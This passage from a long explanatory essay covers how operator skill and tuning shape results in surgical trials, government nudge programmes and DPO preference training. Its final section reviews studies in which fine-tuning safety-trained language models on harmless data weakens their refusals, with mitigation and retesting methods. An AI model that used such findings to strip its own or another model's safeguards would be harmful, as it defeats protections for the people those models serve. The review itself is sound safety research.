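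The question isn't settled, because nobody has run a randomised trial of transcarotid stenting. The two methods also had different operators. Among patients without symptoms, 71% of transcarotid patients were treated by an operator in the busiest quarter of operators, compared with 53% of transfemoral patients. The stroke rate in this group was 2.19 times as high after transfemoral stenting before adjustment, and 1.69 times as high after Columbo and colleagues adjusted for the patients' health and for how many stents the operator and the hospital placed. Among patients with symptoms, the adjustment slightly widened the gap. Also, "new" here means new to the procedure, so a new operator may have been operating on arteries for twenty years.

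### How surgical trials deal with skill

Cook (2009) describes a randomised comparison of two operations for stomach cancer. The newer operation, D2, led to more complications, contrary to earlier studies, and critics replied that the surgeons had still been learning it. Chatfield made much the same complaint about the forecasters in the Box-Jenkins dispute, but surgical researchers have gone further in designing trials around the problem.

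A surgeon's progress can be described as a learning curve with three features: the level at which the surgeon starts, how fast the surgeon improves, and the level at which improvement stops. Cook distinguishes this personal curve from that of the profession, which is still refining the operation itself. Researchers can avoid the profession's curve by waiting until the operation has stopped changing much, but each new surgeon still has to learn it. If researchers wait too long, most surgeons will already be convinced that the operation works, and few will agree to assign patients to it at random.

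Experts-only and pragmatic trials are only two of the ways to handle the personal curve. Each of these four designs answers a different question.

| Design | Who operates | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Experts-only | Surgeons who have finished learning both operations | Which operation is better when experts perform it? |
| Pragmatic | The range of surgeons found in practice | Which operation is better on average with the present surgeons? |
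| Expertise-based | For each operation, surgeons who are expert in it | Which operation is better when its own specialists perform it? |
| Conditional on experience | Surgeons at different, recorded levels of experience | How does the difference between the operations change with experience? |

An experts-only trial needs a rule for who counts as an expert. One trial of hernia repair required surgeons to have done ten keyhole operations and then another five under supervision. Such rules are easy to apply, but they can admit people who are still improving.

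An expertise-based trial randomly assigns each patient to a surgeon who already specialises in one of the operations being compared, so no surgeon has to perform an unfamiliar one. Cook, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Surgeons’ and methodologists’ perceptions of utilising an expertise-based randomised controlled trial design*, interviewed eight surgeons and four specialists in trial methods. Most liked the idea in principle. Surgeons often strongly prefer one operation, and they might be more willing to join a trial that respected that preference. But several interviewees would still start with the standard design, in which the same surgeon performs both operations. If different surgeons perform each operation, a better result may reflect more skilled surgeons rather than a better operation. Waiting lists can also differ, and patients may not want to leave a surgeon they trust.

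The same difficulty would arise in a contest between two AI auditing tools if each team used the tool it had invented. The contest would show what each tool can do for people who know it well, but not which one a new user should choose, and the winning team might have won with either.

Corrigan and colleagues prefer to estimate the difference between two operations at each level of surgeon experience. They suggest recruiting surgeons at chosen levels and balancing the random assignment within each level. If the new operation is worse for novices but better for experts, a hospital can restrict it to experts or have an expert supervise. Unlike a single average, these estimates stay useful as surgeons gain experience. But novices and experts probably treat different patients, so the estimates don't measure the effect of moving a particular patient from a novice to an expert. To measure that,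 researchers would have to randomly assign the surgeon as well as the operation, which Corrigan and colleagues think is rarely feasible.

### The nudge gap

A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. In one example, a US government team rewrote the email asking members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a savings plan. The new version was simpler and more personal, set out clear steps, and stressed what the reader stood to lose.

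DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the records of every trial that two large American "nudge units" had run since 2015. One unit worked with federal agencies and the other mainly with cities. They excluded trials they couldn't compare, such as those with cash incentives, which left 126 trials of 241 nudges on over 23 million people. They compared these with 26 trials from academic journals, which had tested 74 nudges on about half a million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the government trials.

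Involving professors did not appear to make nudges more effective. University faculty led or joined 24 of the federal trials that DellaVigna and Linos studied, and nudges in those trials had an average effect of 1.0 points, the same as in the federal trials overall. The city unit, which designed its trials with its own staff, averaged 1.7 points. The professors weren't assigned to trials at random, so they may have had harder problems. But if academic skill were worth seven points, some of that benefit should have appeared in their trials.

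However, the check doesn't cover average practitioners. The units employed behavioural scientists whose job was to run trials, and an ordinary office that copied a nudge from a journal might have done worse than any of the units.

### How selective publication produced most of it

DellaVigna and Linos then looked for signs that the trials published in journals were an unrepresentative selection. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its *t* statistic, the size of the measured effect divided by its standard error, is at least 1.96. DellaVigna and Linos took the most significant nudge in each paper and found nine papers with a *t* between 1.96 and 2.96, but only two with a *t* between 0.96 and 1.96. The government trials had no such jump at 1.96. The most likely explanation is that many academic trials that narrowly missed significance were never published, either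 because journals rejected them or because the researchers didn't bother to write them up.

The journal trials' small samples made the selection more damaging. The median nudge went to 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the government trials. At those sample sizes, the smallest true effect that a trial had an 80% chance of detecting was 6.3 percentage points in the journals and 0.8 in the government trials. One can calculate from these figures how far a published result would have to overstate the true effect.

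1. An effect with an 80% chance of detection is about 2.8 standard errors in size. The standard error of the median journal nudge was therefore 6.3/2.8 = 2.25 points.
2. To be significant, its measured effect had to reach 1.96 × 2.25 = 4.4 points.
3. If the true effect was 1.4 points, only about one trial in eleven would measure a gain that large, and each of them would overstate the truth at least threefold.

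The same calculation gives a threshold of under 0.6 points for the median government nudge, so a true effect of 1.4 points would nearly always pass.

To estimate the bias, DellaVigna and Linos fitted a statistical model in which true effects vary from nudge to nudge and papers without a significant result are less likely to be published. The model fitted the data best when such papers were a tenth as likely to be published as other papers. They then simulated the average effect, in percentage points, under different conditions.

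| Conditions | Journal nudges | Government nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Small samples, selective publication | 7.33 | 3.35 |
| Large samples, selective publication | 6.26 | 2.43 |
| Small samples, everything published | 3.81 | 1.39 |
| Large samples, everything published | 3.78 | 1.40 |

Small samples inflate the average effect only when results that are low by chance go unpublished. If the government's nudge trials had been small and selectively published, the nudges would have seemed more than twice as effective as they were, even with the same people running them.

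In this model, selective publication accounts for 66% of the gap between journals and government, with a standard error of 26 points. Including the type of nudge raises the share to 77%. DellaVigna and Linos summarise this as about 70%. In a 2020 draft they wrote that publication bias could account for the full difference, so the exact share depends on the model, but it seems fairly safe to say that it is large.

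Most of the rest came from differences between the nudges. Meeting people in person tends to work better than sending a letter, and 28% of the nudges in the journals did this, compared with fewer than 1% of the government's. Government staff also reported ending up further from the design they wanted. These are differences in method and setting, and a more skilled team in the same office would have faced the same constraints.

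DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the government result. The median academic expected 4.0 points and the median practitioner 1.95. The practitioners were closer, perhaps because they had seen ordinary results that never reached a journal.

This explanation applies much less to the carotid trials. Trials that large would probably have been published whatever they found, and nobody selected them for their low death rates.

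### A change in what was measured

Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Nudges*, think publication bias doesn't explain the whole gap. They analysed 123 trials, including many of the same ones, and found that effects were 5.7 points larger in the academic trials. They argue that part of this gap reflects how willing people already were to act. Nudges had little effect where hardly anyone would have acted anyway. Effects were largest where about 30% of people acted without a nudge, and smaller above that level, presumably because fewer people were left to persuade. This fits DellaVigna and Linos's data, in which 26% of people acted without a nudge in the journals' trials and 17% in the government's.

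The other part concerns how researchers counted success. Saccardo and colleagues reanalysed a trial in which UCLA Health, a Californian hospital group, texted patients a reminder to book a COVID-19 vaccination. Within four weeks, the reminder had raised vaccinations at UCLA Health by 2.8 percentage points. When the researchers counted vaccinations anywhere in California, the increase was 1.0 points after four weeks and 0.05 points after eight, and the eight-week difference could easily have been chance. Most of the patients who responded would have been vaccinated elsewhere or a little later without the reminder.

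The message, the patients and the operators were the same throughout, but nearly all the effect vanished when the researchers counted vaccinations more broadly. This reminder would have disappointed a government that cared about vaccinations in the whole state, however well it ran the programme. Saccardo and colleagues report that willingness and the choice of measure help explain the gap between academic and government trials, even after they control for publication bias. Their evidence from the 123 trials is only correlational, and both accounts can be partly right.

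Worse results in later use do not by themselves show that the later operators lacked skill. An engineer who gets a sixth of the improvement that a paper reported for a safety method may have applied it badly. Or she may have got the method's typical result, while the paper reported a lucky one or tested the method more narrowly. Seeing the inventors' unpublished attempts would help her tell which explanation is right.

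## Training on human preferences: how much depends on tuning

Inventors rarely publish their failed attempts, but other researchers have published results for direct preference optimization (DPO) with both good and bad settings. In one study, DPO either greatly improved the same model or made it worse, depending on two numbers the engineer chooses.

### Training with a reward model

Before DPO, preference training usually meant reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three stages.

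1. Engineers fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. The result is the starting model.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Engineers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

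For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the reward model's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here r is the score, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50% and 2 into about 88%, so a reward model that scores one answer two points above another implies about an 88% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer.

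The third stage needs a brake. A reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and a language model that strays too far may hit on answers that score well without being good. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for straying, and the language model learns to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

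### How DPO does without one

This maximisation problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used to remove the reward model. The ideal language model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then divides by a factor Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

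Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

−log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)))

The engineer can now train the language model directly on the pairs, without using a reward model or generating new answers during training.

Suppose training has made the preferred answer twice as likely as it was at the start and the rejected one half as likely, shifting the ratio between them by a factor of 4. The formula inside the logarithm then gives 67% with β at 0.5, but only 53% with β at 0.1. To reach 90%, the ratio must shift by a factor of 81 with β at 0.5 and about 3.5 billion with β at 0.1. Shifts that large are possible because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so small changes to hundreds of words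 multiply up. Training therefore keeps pushing the model for longer when β is low, which is why a low β lets the model change more.

Rafailov and colleagues described reinforcement learning from human feedback as complex and often unstable. They wrote that direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the need for "significant hyperparameter tuning", and in their tests, on models of up to six billion weights, it generally did as well or better. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) attribute the amount of research that followed to DPO's elegant theory and modest computing requirements. DPO seemed to offer engineers a method as easy to use as exponential smoothing.

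The engineer still has to choose β, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the length of training, the starting model and the preference pairs. The choice of pairs alone can matter a good deal. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained the same eight-billion-weight model separately on each of five public datasets, with everything else fixed. DPO raised its average score over 14 tests from 50.1 to between 50.2 and 54.0, depending on the dataset. For four of the five datasets, an independent reward model's rankings matched only 70–80% of the recorded preferences.

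### The same method with different settings

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, ran DPO on five Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, and on three Llama models. They trained every model with the same nine combinations of learning rate (1, 2 or 4 millionths) and β (0.01, 0.02 or 0.04), and most of the Qwen3 models with several more. They evaluated each finished model on four chat tests, in which a judge model compares answers, and on seven fixed tests of subjects such as mathematics, science and common sense.

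The range was widest for the model with four billion weights. Its best and worst settings were about 295 points apart on the Elo scale used in chess, so the best version would win about 84% of comparisons with the worst. The best DPO version was 176 points above the starting model, so the worst was about 120 points below it and would lose to it about two times in three. None of these settings was extreme, since the learning rate and β each varied only eightfold.

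Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting only once, so chance may have widened the gap a little. But Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, also found that a poor β can cancel the benefit of DPO. They varied β on a different model with seven billion weights. Most values other than 0.01 gave a much lower chat score, and some left the model scoring lower than it had before DPO. They were introducing a rival method, so they had some interest in showing that DPO is sensitive to its settings.

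### An engineer who watches the validation loss

Suppose an engineer decides to tune the settings. She holds back some of her preference pairs, trains a model with each of several settings, and keeps the one with the lowest DPO loss on the held-back pairs. This "validation loss" is a standard signal in machine learning, takes little compute, and requires no judge model.

Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss would have served a practitioner badly in the main experiment of Mahadik and colleagues. They measured each choice's shortfall on a scale from 0, for the best available setting, to 1, for the worst. Averaged over the five Qwen3 models, the setting with the lowest validation loss had a shortfall of 0.50 on the fixed tests and 0.62 on the chat tests. If scores were spread evenly between best and worst, picking a setting at random would give an average shortfall of 0.5. For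 the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst for chat, but two judge models disagreed about how to rank that model's settings, so this case shouldn't count for much.

One problem is that the formula for the loss includes β. In the example above, where the ratio has shifted by a factor of 4, the loss is 0.41 with β at 0.5 and 0.63 with β at 0.1. The model could be identical in both cases, so a difference in loss between settings partly reflects the difference in β. This is only part of the explanation, because even among settings with the same β, lower loss went with better test scores for some models and worse scores for others. The loss measures how the model's probabilities have shifted on answers that somebody else wrote, whereas the chat tests measure the answers the model writes itself. Liao and colleagues likewise found that training curves and validation results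 looked similar across settings whose chat scores differed sharply.

A more sophisticated engineer might automate the search, as Mahadik and colleagues did in preliminary runs. Their optimiser proposed 20 settings for each model, searching for the lowest validation loss. The table shows where its choice ranked among the runs with complete results.

| Model size (billion weights) | Runs compared | Rank on chat tests | Rank on fixed tests | Rank on all tests |
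|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| 1.7 | 18 | 16 | 10 | 15 |
| 4 | 19 | 16 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 16 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| 14 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

With the largest model, she would have found the best setting overall and concluded that her procedure worked. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the same procedure would have given her one of the worst of the 18 chat models. The program searched well both times, but nobody can tell from the loss alone which case they are in.

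Copying settings that worked for someone else is also risky. The best setting for the model with 1.7 billion weights was almost the worst of the nine for the model with 4 billion. Mahadik and colleagues also tested the nine settings on a different preference dataset. At 8 and 14 billion weights, the best setting for each dataset was the worst for the other. At 0.6 billion, the same setting was best for both.

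They recommend starting several short runs on the model one intends to use, evaluating them on several chat tests, and continuing only the promising ones. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings already resembled the final one, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.90. Following this advice takes money as well as knowledge. In simulations based on the recorded runs, search programs that learn from earlier results beat random search when they had enough computing time, but with the equivalent of about two full runs, none did detectably better than random. A skilled engineer with that budget might therefore do no better than a novice who guesses from the same range, and her poor result would reflect her budget rather than her skill.

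### Twenty versions of DPO

If DPO is hard to tune, a better version might help, and researchers have proposed dozens of variants. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared plain DPO with 19 of them on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using the same data and software throughout. Li ran each method five times with different random seeds and measured the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

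Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Li found no variant significantly better, including the best, ORPO, which averaged 53.9%. One variant, SimPO, was significantly worse, at 38.2%. Li estimates that the choice of loss function changes the score by about one percentage point, compared with about 50 for model size, 10 for the broad type of training, and 9 for whether the model learns from answers it writes during training or from a fixed collection.

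The one-point estimate looks too low, since the variants' averages ranged over more than 15 points. The test could also easily have missed a useful gain of three or four points, because a variant whose results varied between runs as much as plain DPO's would have had to score about six points higher to count as significantly better. The five runs weren't fully independent, because a software fault had stopped the random seed from changing the order of the training data. Twelve of the 20 methods had exactly the same final loss in all five runs. Li later corrected the fault and reran five methods at this size, including DPO and SimPO, and they ranked in the same order as before.

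Li left the variants untuned and describes this as realistic practitioner usage. The study is therefore informative about how the variants perform for engineers who don't tune, but not about what each can do when tuned. Li ran SimPO with β at 0.1, whereas *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 2 to 8 for it. SimPO's poor results may be due more to this setting than to the method.

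The ranking also changed with the size of the model. This table gives GSM8K scores from Li's main comparison, as percentages.

| Training | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Imitating correct answers | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

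SimPO ranked last of these three kinds of training on a small model but first at seven billion parameters, with the same β throughout. An engineer who chose a method by testing on the small model would have rejected it. But much of the reversal comes from how the models formatted their answers. The strict scoring used here rejects correct answers in the wrong format, which is also why scores collapse at three billion. Under a looser rule for what counts as an answer, DPO led at seven billion with 85.0%, and SimPO had 81.0%.

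### Claims for new variants

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with seven alternatives in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tuned each method, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates, and found that many previously reported advantages disappeared.

Two of the alternatives, ORPO and ASFT, originally had no β to adjust, which amounts to fixing it at 1. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one. On a summarising task, tuning it raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points, to 90.2%, and ASFT's by 43.4 points, to 87.2%, which cut ORPO's lead from about 39 points to three. If experts tune β and average practitioners don't, the size of that lead depends on who uses the methods, which is a method-operator interaction, though both groups would still prefer ORPO. An engineer who followed ASFT's original instructions perfectly would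 have got the poor result, as with differencing in Box-Jenkins.

Some differences remained after tuning. Four of the methods, including DPO, train on the gap between the two answers in a pair, while the other four treat each answer separately. On one chat test, with a model of eight billion weights, the first four methods won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons and the other four won 13.5% to 17.3%.

These results are a reason to discount the margin by which a new variant beats DPO in its inventors' own paper. The inventors know their method well and may put less effort into tuning its rival. Even without a difference in skill, the winner's curse favours the method that gets more attempts. Suppose a new variant is exactly as good as DPO, and its inventors try 24 settings and report the best score, but run DPO only once. If the settings made no difference, and results varied between runs as much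 as plain DPO's did in Li's study, the new variant would still come out more than four points ahead on average, which is about the size of ORPO's lead. Retraining both methods with fresh seeds after choosing the settings would remove this advantage, and giving both the same tuning budget would make the comparison fairer.

### Taking a choice away from the engineer

Forecasters eventually made Box-Jenkins easier to use by having software make the analyst's choices. Fan and colleagues attempt something similar with SimPO, which has two interacting settings, β and the margin γ by which the preferred answer should beat the rejected one. Lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised their model's win rate from 3.2% to 49.5% on one kind of data but made almost no difference on another.

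Their method, ξ-DPO, replaces both settings with a single target, ξ. For each pair, it takes the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) of the preferred answer, a⁺, and of the rejected answer, a⁻, and computes

m = (a⁺ − a⁻) / |a⁺ + a⁻|

If a⁺ is −1.0 and a⁻ is −1.5, then m is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. Multiplying both numbers by β would not change m, so β cancels out. Training pushes m up towards ξ, and pairs already past ξ have almost no effect. To set ξ, the engineer computes m for every pair with the starting model and uses a high percentile of the results, which requires no trial training runs.

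The right percentile depends on the data. Fan and colleagues use the 95th for "low-gap" data, in which the two answers tend to be close in quality, and the 99.9th for "high-gap" data. With this rule, ξ-DPO beat carefully tuned SimPO in all four main comparisons, by 1.9 to 3.3 points on a chat test that corrects for answer length. Moderate changes to the percentile made little difference. On low-gap data, the win rate was 56.4% at the 90th percentile and 57.5% at the 95th.

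But the engineer still has to classify the data correctly as low-gap or high-gap. When Fan and colleagues used the 99.9th percentile on low-gap data, the win rate fell from 57.5% to 19.2%, below the starting model's 24.0%. Using the 95th percentile on high-gap data lowered the win rate by only about four points, so an engineer who is unsure should probably choose the 95th. Fan and colleagues suggest classifying the data by the strength of the reward model that ranked the answers, since a strong one can separate answers of similar quality. That is little help to a company whose own staff wrote the pairs. The engineer also has to choose a learning rate, and Fan and colleagues used a different one for each family of models.

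Even so, ξ-DPO replaces a compute-heavy search over two settings with a calculation and a yes-or-no judgement, and someone could write software to warn about the dangerous mistake. But all the published results come from its inventors. A fair test of whether it is easier to use would give it and SimPO to engineers who had used neither.

### Settings and people

These studies compared settings, not engineers, so the range of results shows how much could go wrong but not how often it does. Average practitioners may mostly use sensible defaults, or notice that a model has become worse as soon as they talk to it. They may also make mistakes that no grid of settings includes, such as labelling the preferred answers as the rejected ones. To measure the effect of skill, researchers would have to give experienced and inexperienced engineers the same model, data and budget, as Carbone and colleagues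 did with forecasters.

The scores also mostly measure mathematics and general helpfulness. Mahadik and colleagues tested whether models repeat common misconceptions, and Liao and colleagues tested their own method on data about harmlessness, but neither DPO's 295-point range nor Li's comparison of variants concerns safety. For the Qwen3 model with eight billion weights, the best learning rate for the fixed tests was ten times the best rate for chat. The best settings for safety could well be different again, so an engineer who tunes for helpfulness can't assume she has also tuned for safety.

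## What ordinary fine-tuning does to a model's safety training

Many engineers never do any safety training themselves. They take a model that its developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests and fine-tune it on their own harmless data, such as customer questions or medical notes. This fine-tuning can unintentionally undo some of the safety training, even if the developer did it well.

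In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned safety-trained models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave highly harmful answers to 5.5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 31.8% after one pass through the data. For Meta's Llama 2, the figure rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. With other learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples behind each update), it ranged from 15.8% to 46.4%.

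### How much safety models lose

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the experiment to see how much the result varied. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on 14,624 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly, a similar collection. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. A further experiment on Llama brought the total to 150 fine-tuned versions. They gave each version 440 unsafe requests and used a judge model to count how many that version fulfilled.

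Fine-tuning substantially raised this count for both models and both datasets, but the size of the increase varied. After four passes through Dolly, one Llama version fulfilled 73% of the requests and another 82%, a difference of about 40 requests. The two versions were trained on the same data with the same settings and differed only in their random seed, though chance in the wording of their answers also contributed to the gap. A higher temperature, which makes a model pick its words more randomly, made the Llama versions somewhat more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral versions.

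It is unclear how much safety training these models had to lose. The paper describes both as instruction-tuned but links to the versions that Meta and Mistral released without instruction training.

Some of the same researchers later found much smaller losses in safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies chose their training settings arbitrarily, whereas an engineer would choose the settings that work best for the task. They fine-tuned four models on mathematics and on science questions, keeping the most accurate version each time. The share of harmful answers rose by less than two percentage points in four of the eight cases and fell in the other four, with the largest drop in a Qwen model, from 27.0% to 8.5%.

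However, Vishnubhotla and colleagues didn't vary the learning rate. *DataRx* (2026) reports that higher learning rates generally give better task accuracy, and suggests that studies using low rates may have underestimated the danger. An engineer who tunes the learning rate for accuracy might therefore lose more safety than they found.

The training data matters as well. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), who built *SafeTune*, a software library for measuring and repairing such losses, fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data. The average refusal rate over seven tests fell in 15 of 16 cases. Training on mathematics lowered it by 0 to 5.6 points, while training on Dolly, a dataset of general instructions, lowered it by 26 to 44. Training on computer code lowered it by 0.3 points in one model and 64.5 in another. The differences between datasets may explain why Fraser and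 colleagues, who used general instructions, saw larger losses than the later study, which used mathematics and science data.

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, came closest to testing what average practitioners do. They collected the settings files of 49,982 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and based their own fine-tuning on the most common settings. About 96% of these models used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Across 235 fine-tuned versions, safety fell by an average of 2.58 points out of 100, a drop that could easily be due to chance. That average excludes 29 versions that crashed or could no longer hold a conversation, but a developer would probably notice those failures.

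Fine-tuning has also had mixed effects on the safety of released models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from. UltraMedical had become safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe had become less safe. Fine-tuning on a harmless task often seems to weaken refusals, sometimes severely, but a developer can't tell from the task alone how it will affect her model.

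### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

In one experiment, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with the Llama model's own. Fine-tuning on these did far less damage. A model has little to learn from answers it would have given anyway, so its weights probably change less.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, measured where the weights move. They trained one copy of a model towards safe answers and another towards harmful ones, which gave them a safe and a harmful direction of change. They then fine-tuned the original on harmless data and computed

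drift = (θₜ − θ₀) · v

where θ₀ is the list of weights at the start, θₜ is the list after *t* steps, and v is an arrow of length one in the safe or the harmful direction. Drift in the harmful direction grew throughout training, while drift in the safe direction stayed near zero. Moving the weights along these directions on purpose also changed the model's safety as expected, so the drift is probably more than a side effect.

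Safety didn't fall in proportion to the harmful drift. In one run on 5,000 Dolly examples, the model's safety score slipped from about 5 to 4 while the drift grew from 0 to 6. The score then dropped below 1, even though the drift had slowed. A developer who checks safety early in training could therefore be reassured too soon. Training on more data also did more damage, with a final score of 3.8 after 3,000 Alpaca examples and −0.3 after 50,000.

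Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, propose that safety training is more fragile when its examples resemble the later training data. They did their own safety training because companies rarely publish their safety data, and used examples that were either similar or dissimilar to the later task. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model gave harmful answers to 44.7% of harmful requests if its 5,000 safety examples were similar and 39.7% if they were dissimilar. With only 1,000 safety examples, the rate was 56.3% for randomly selected examples and 48.3% for similar ones, which the theory doesn't predict. Similarity may matter, but it seems to explain only a small part of the loss of safety.

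After fine-tuning, a model may still recognise harmful requests but no longer refuse them. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning disturbs the last steps of the computation, where the model turns what it has recognised into a refusal. They restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing by copying in the last layer's activity from the model before fine-tuning. This is weak evidence, because the last layer's activity almost directly determines the next word, so copying it would restore refusals wherever the damage occurred. Their better evidence is that a small number of safety examples restored the refusals. Ten were enough to bring harmful answers down to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000.

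### Changing less of the model

A developer can reduce the loss of safety training by using LoRA instead of updating all the weights. Guo and colleagues compared the two methods by fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on Alpaca data.

| Fine-tuning | Harmful answers | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
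| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and batch size, so the difference in results may not be due to LoRA alone. Still, LoRA requires no special knowledge, and most people who share such models already use it.

The LoRA model in the last row is the most worrying because it still works almost as well as the original. A developer who checked only whether it did its job would find nothing wrong. The damage to the model in the row above would soon be noticed, since guessing gives 25% on MMLU.

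### Mixing in safety examples

The developer can also add harmful requests with suitable refusals to her data. Hsiung and colleagues added 3% of such examples. Harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 2.7% after training on chat summaries and from 32.3% to 21.7% after training on Alpaca, with little change in how well the model did its task.

Adding safety examples to fine-tuning data may take more skill than it appears to. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that it works well only within a narrow range of learning rates, though the paper was promoting a rival method. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives mathematically that added examples protect better the more they resemble the original safety data. Outside developers seldom have that data, and Hsiung and colleagues advise companies to keep it confidential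 so that nobody can exploit it. Following their advice could weaken this protection for honest developers.

Training on safety examples can even make a model less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes fine-tuning meant to help models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. The models became easier to jailbreak, and none of the learning rates tried produced an overall improvement.

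### Special training methods and repairs

Researchers have published dozens of methods for protecting safety during fine-tuning or restoring it afterwards. Yang and colleagues report that AsFT, which restricts the direction in which the weights can move, needs no careful tuning, because it works with its main setting anywhere between 0.1 and 10. Seth and colleagues found that AsFT was one of seven methods that barely did better than unprotected fine-tuning and failed to carry over between model families. They ran each method only once, so it's hard to say whether the methods are weak or needed different settings.

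SafeLoRA adjusts the weights after LoRA training to keep them closer to the original safety training. It also gave uneven results when Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried it on a Llama model with eight billion weights, again keeping the most accurate versions. For mathematics, SafeLoRA cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. For science, harmful answers rose from 3.6% to 6.7% and accuracy fell by four points.

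A patch meant to restore a model's safety training after fine-tuning can do more damage than the fine-tuning did if it is applied too strongly. Seth and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 8,000 medical consultations, and its refusal rate on one safety test fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. They then applied a patch that adds the weight changes made by safety training to the model's weights. At full strength, the patch reduced refusals to 13.5% and lowered the model's score on a medical exam from 50.6% to 20.7%. At a strength of 0.2, it raised refusals to 72.0%, and the exam score was 50.0%. The patch takes about three seconds to compute, but the developer needs two compatible reference models and has to find the right strength by testing.

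### Testing the model again

All of these measures therefore depend on a safety test after fine-tuning, and the developer has to know what to test. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on a general safety test fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts about fair lending, the share of answers that justified a decision by characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. A developer who knew a lot about language models but little about lending law might have run only the general test and released the model.

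The practitioner also has to read some of the answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained two Qwen models on a multiple-choice test, and the models began to answer safety questions with single letters too. The judge model marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe, so the trained models appeared far more dangerous than before. A good average can also hide individual prompts on which a model has become less safe, so *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) recommends limiting how often this happens.

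The company that offers the fine-tuning could do some of this work instead. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the model fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than before. They found a mention of a safety evaluation in the service's log and concluded that OpenAI had probably built in safeguards, which would protect developers even if they didn't know they needed protection.

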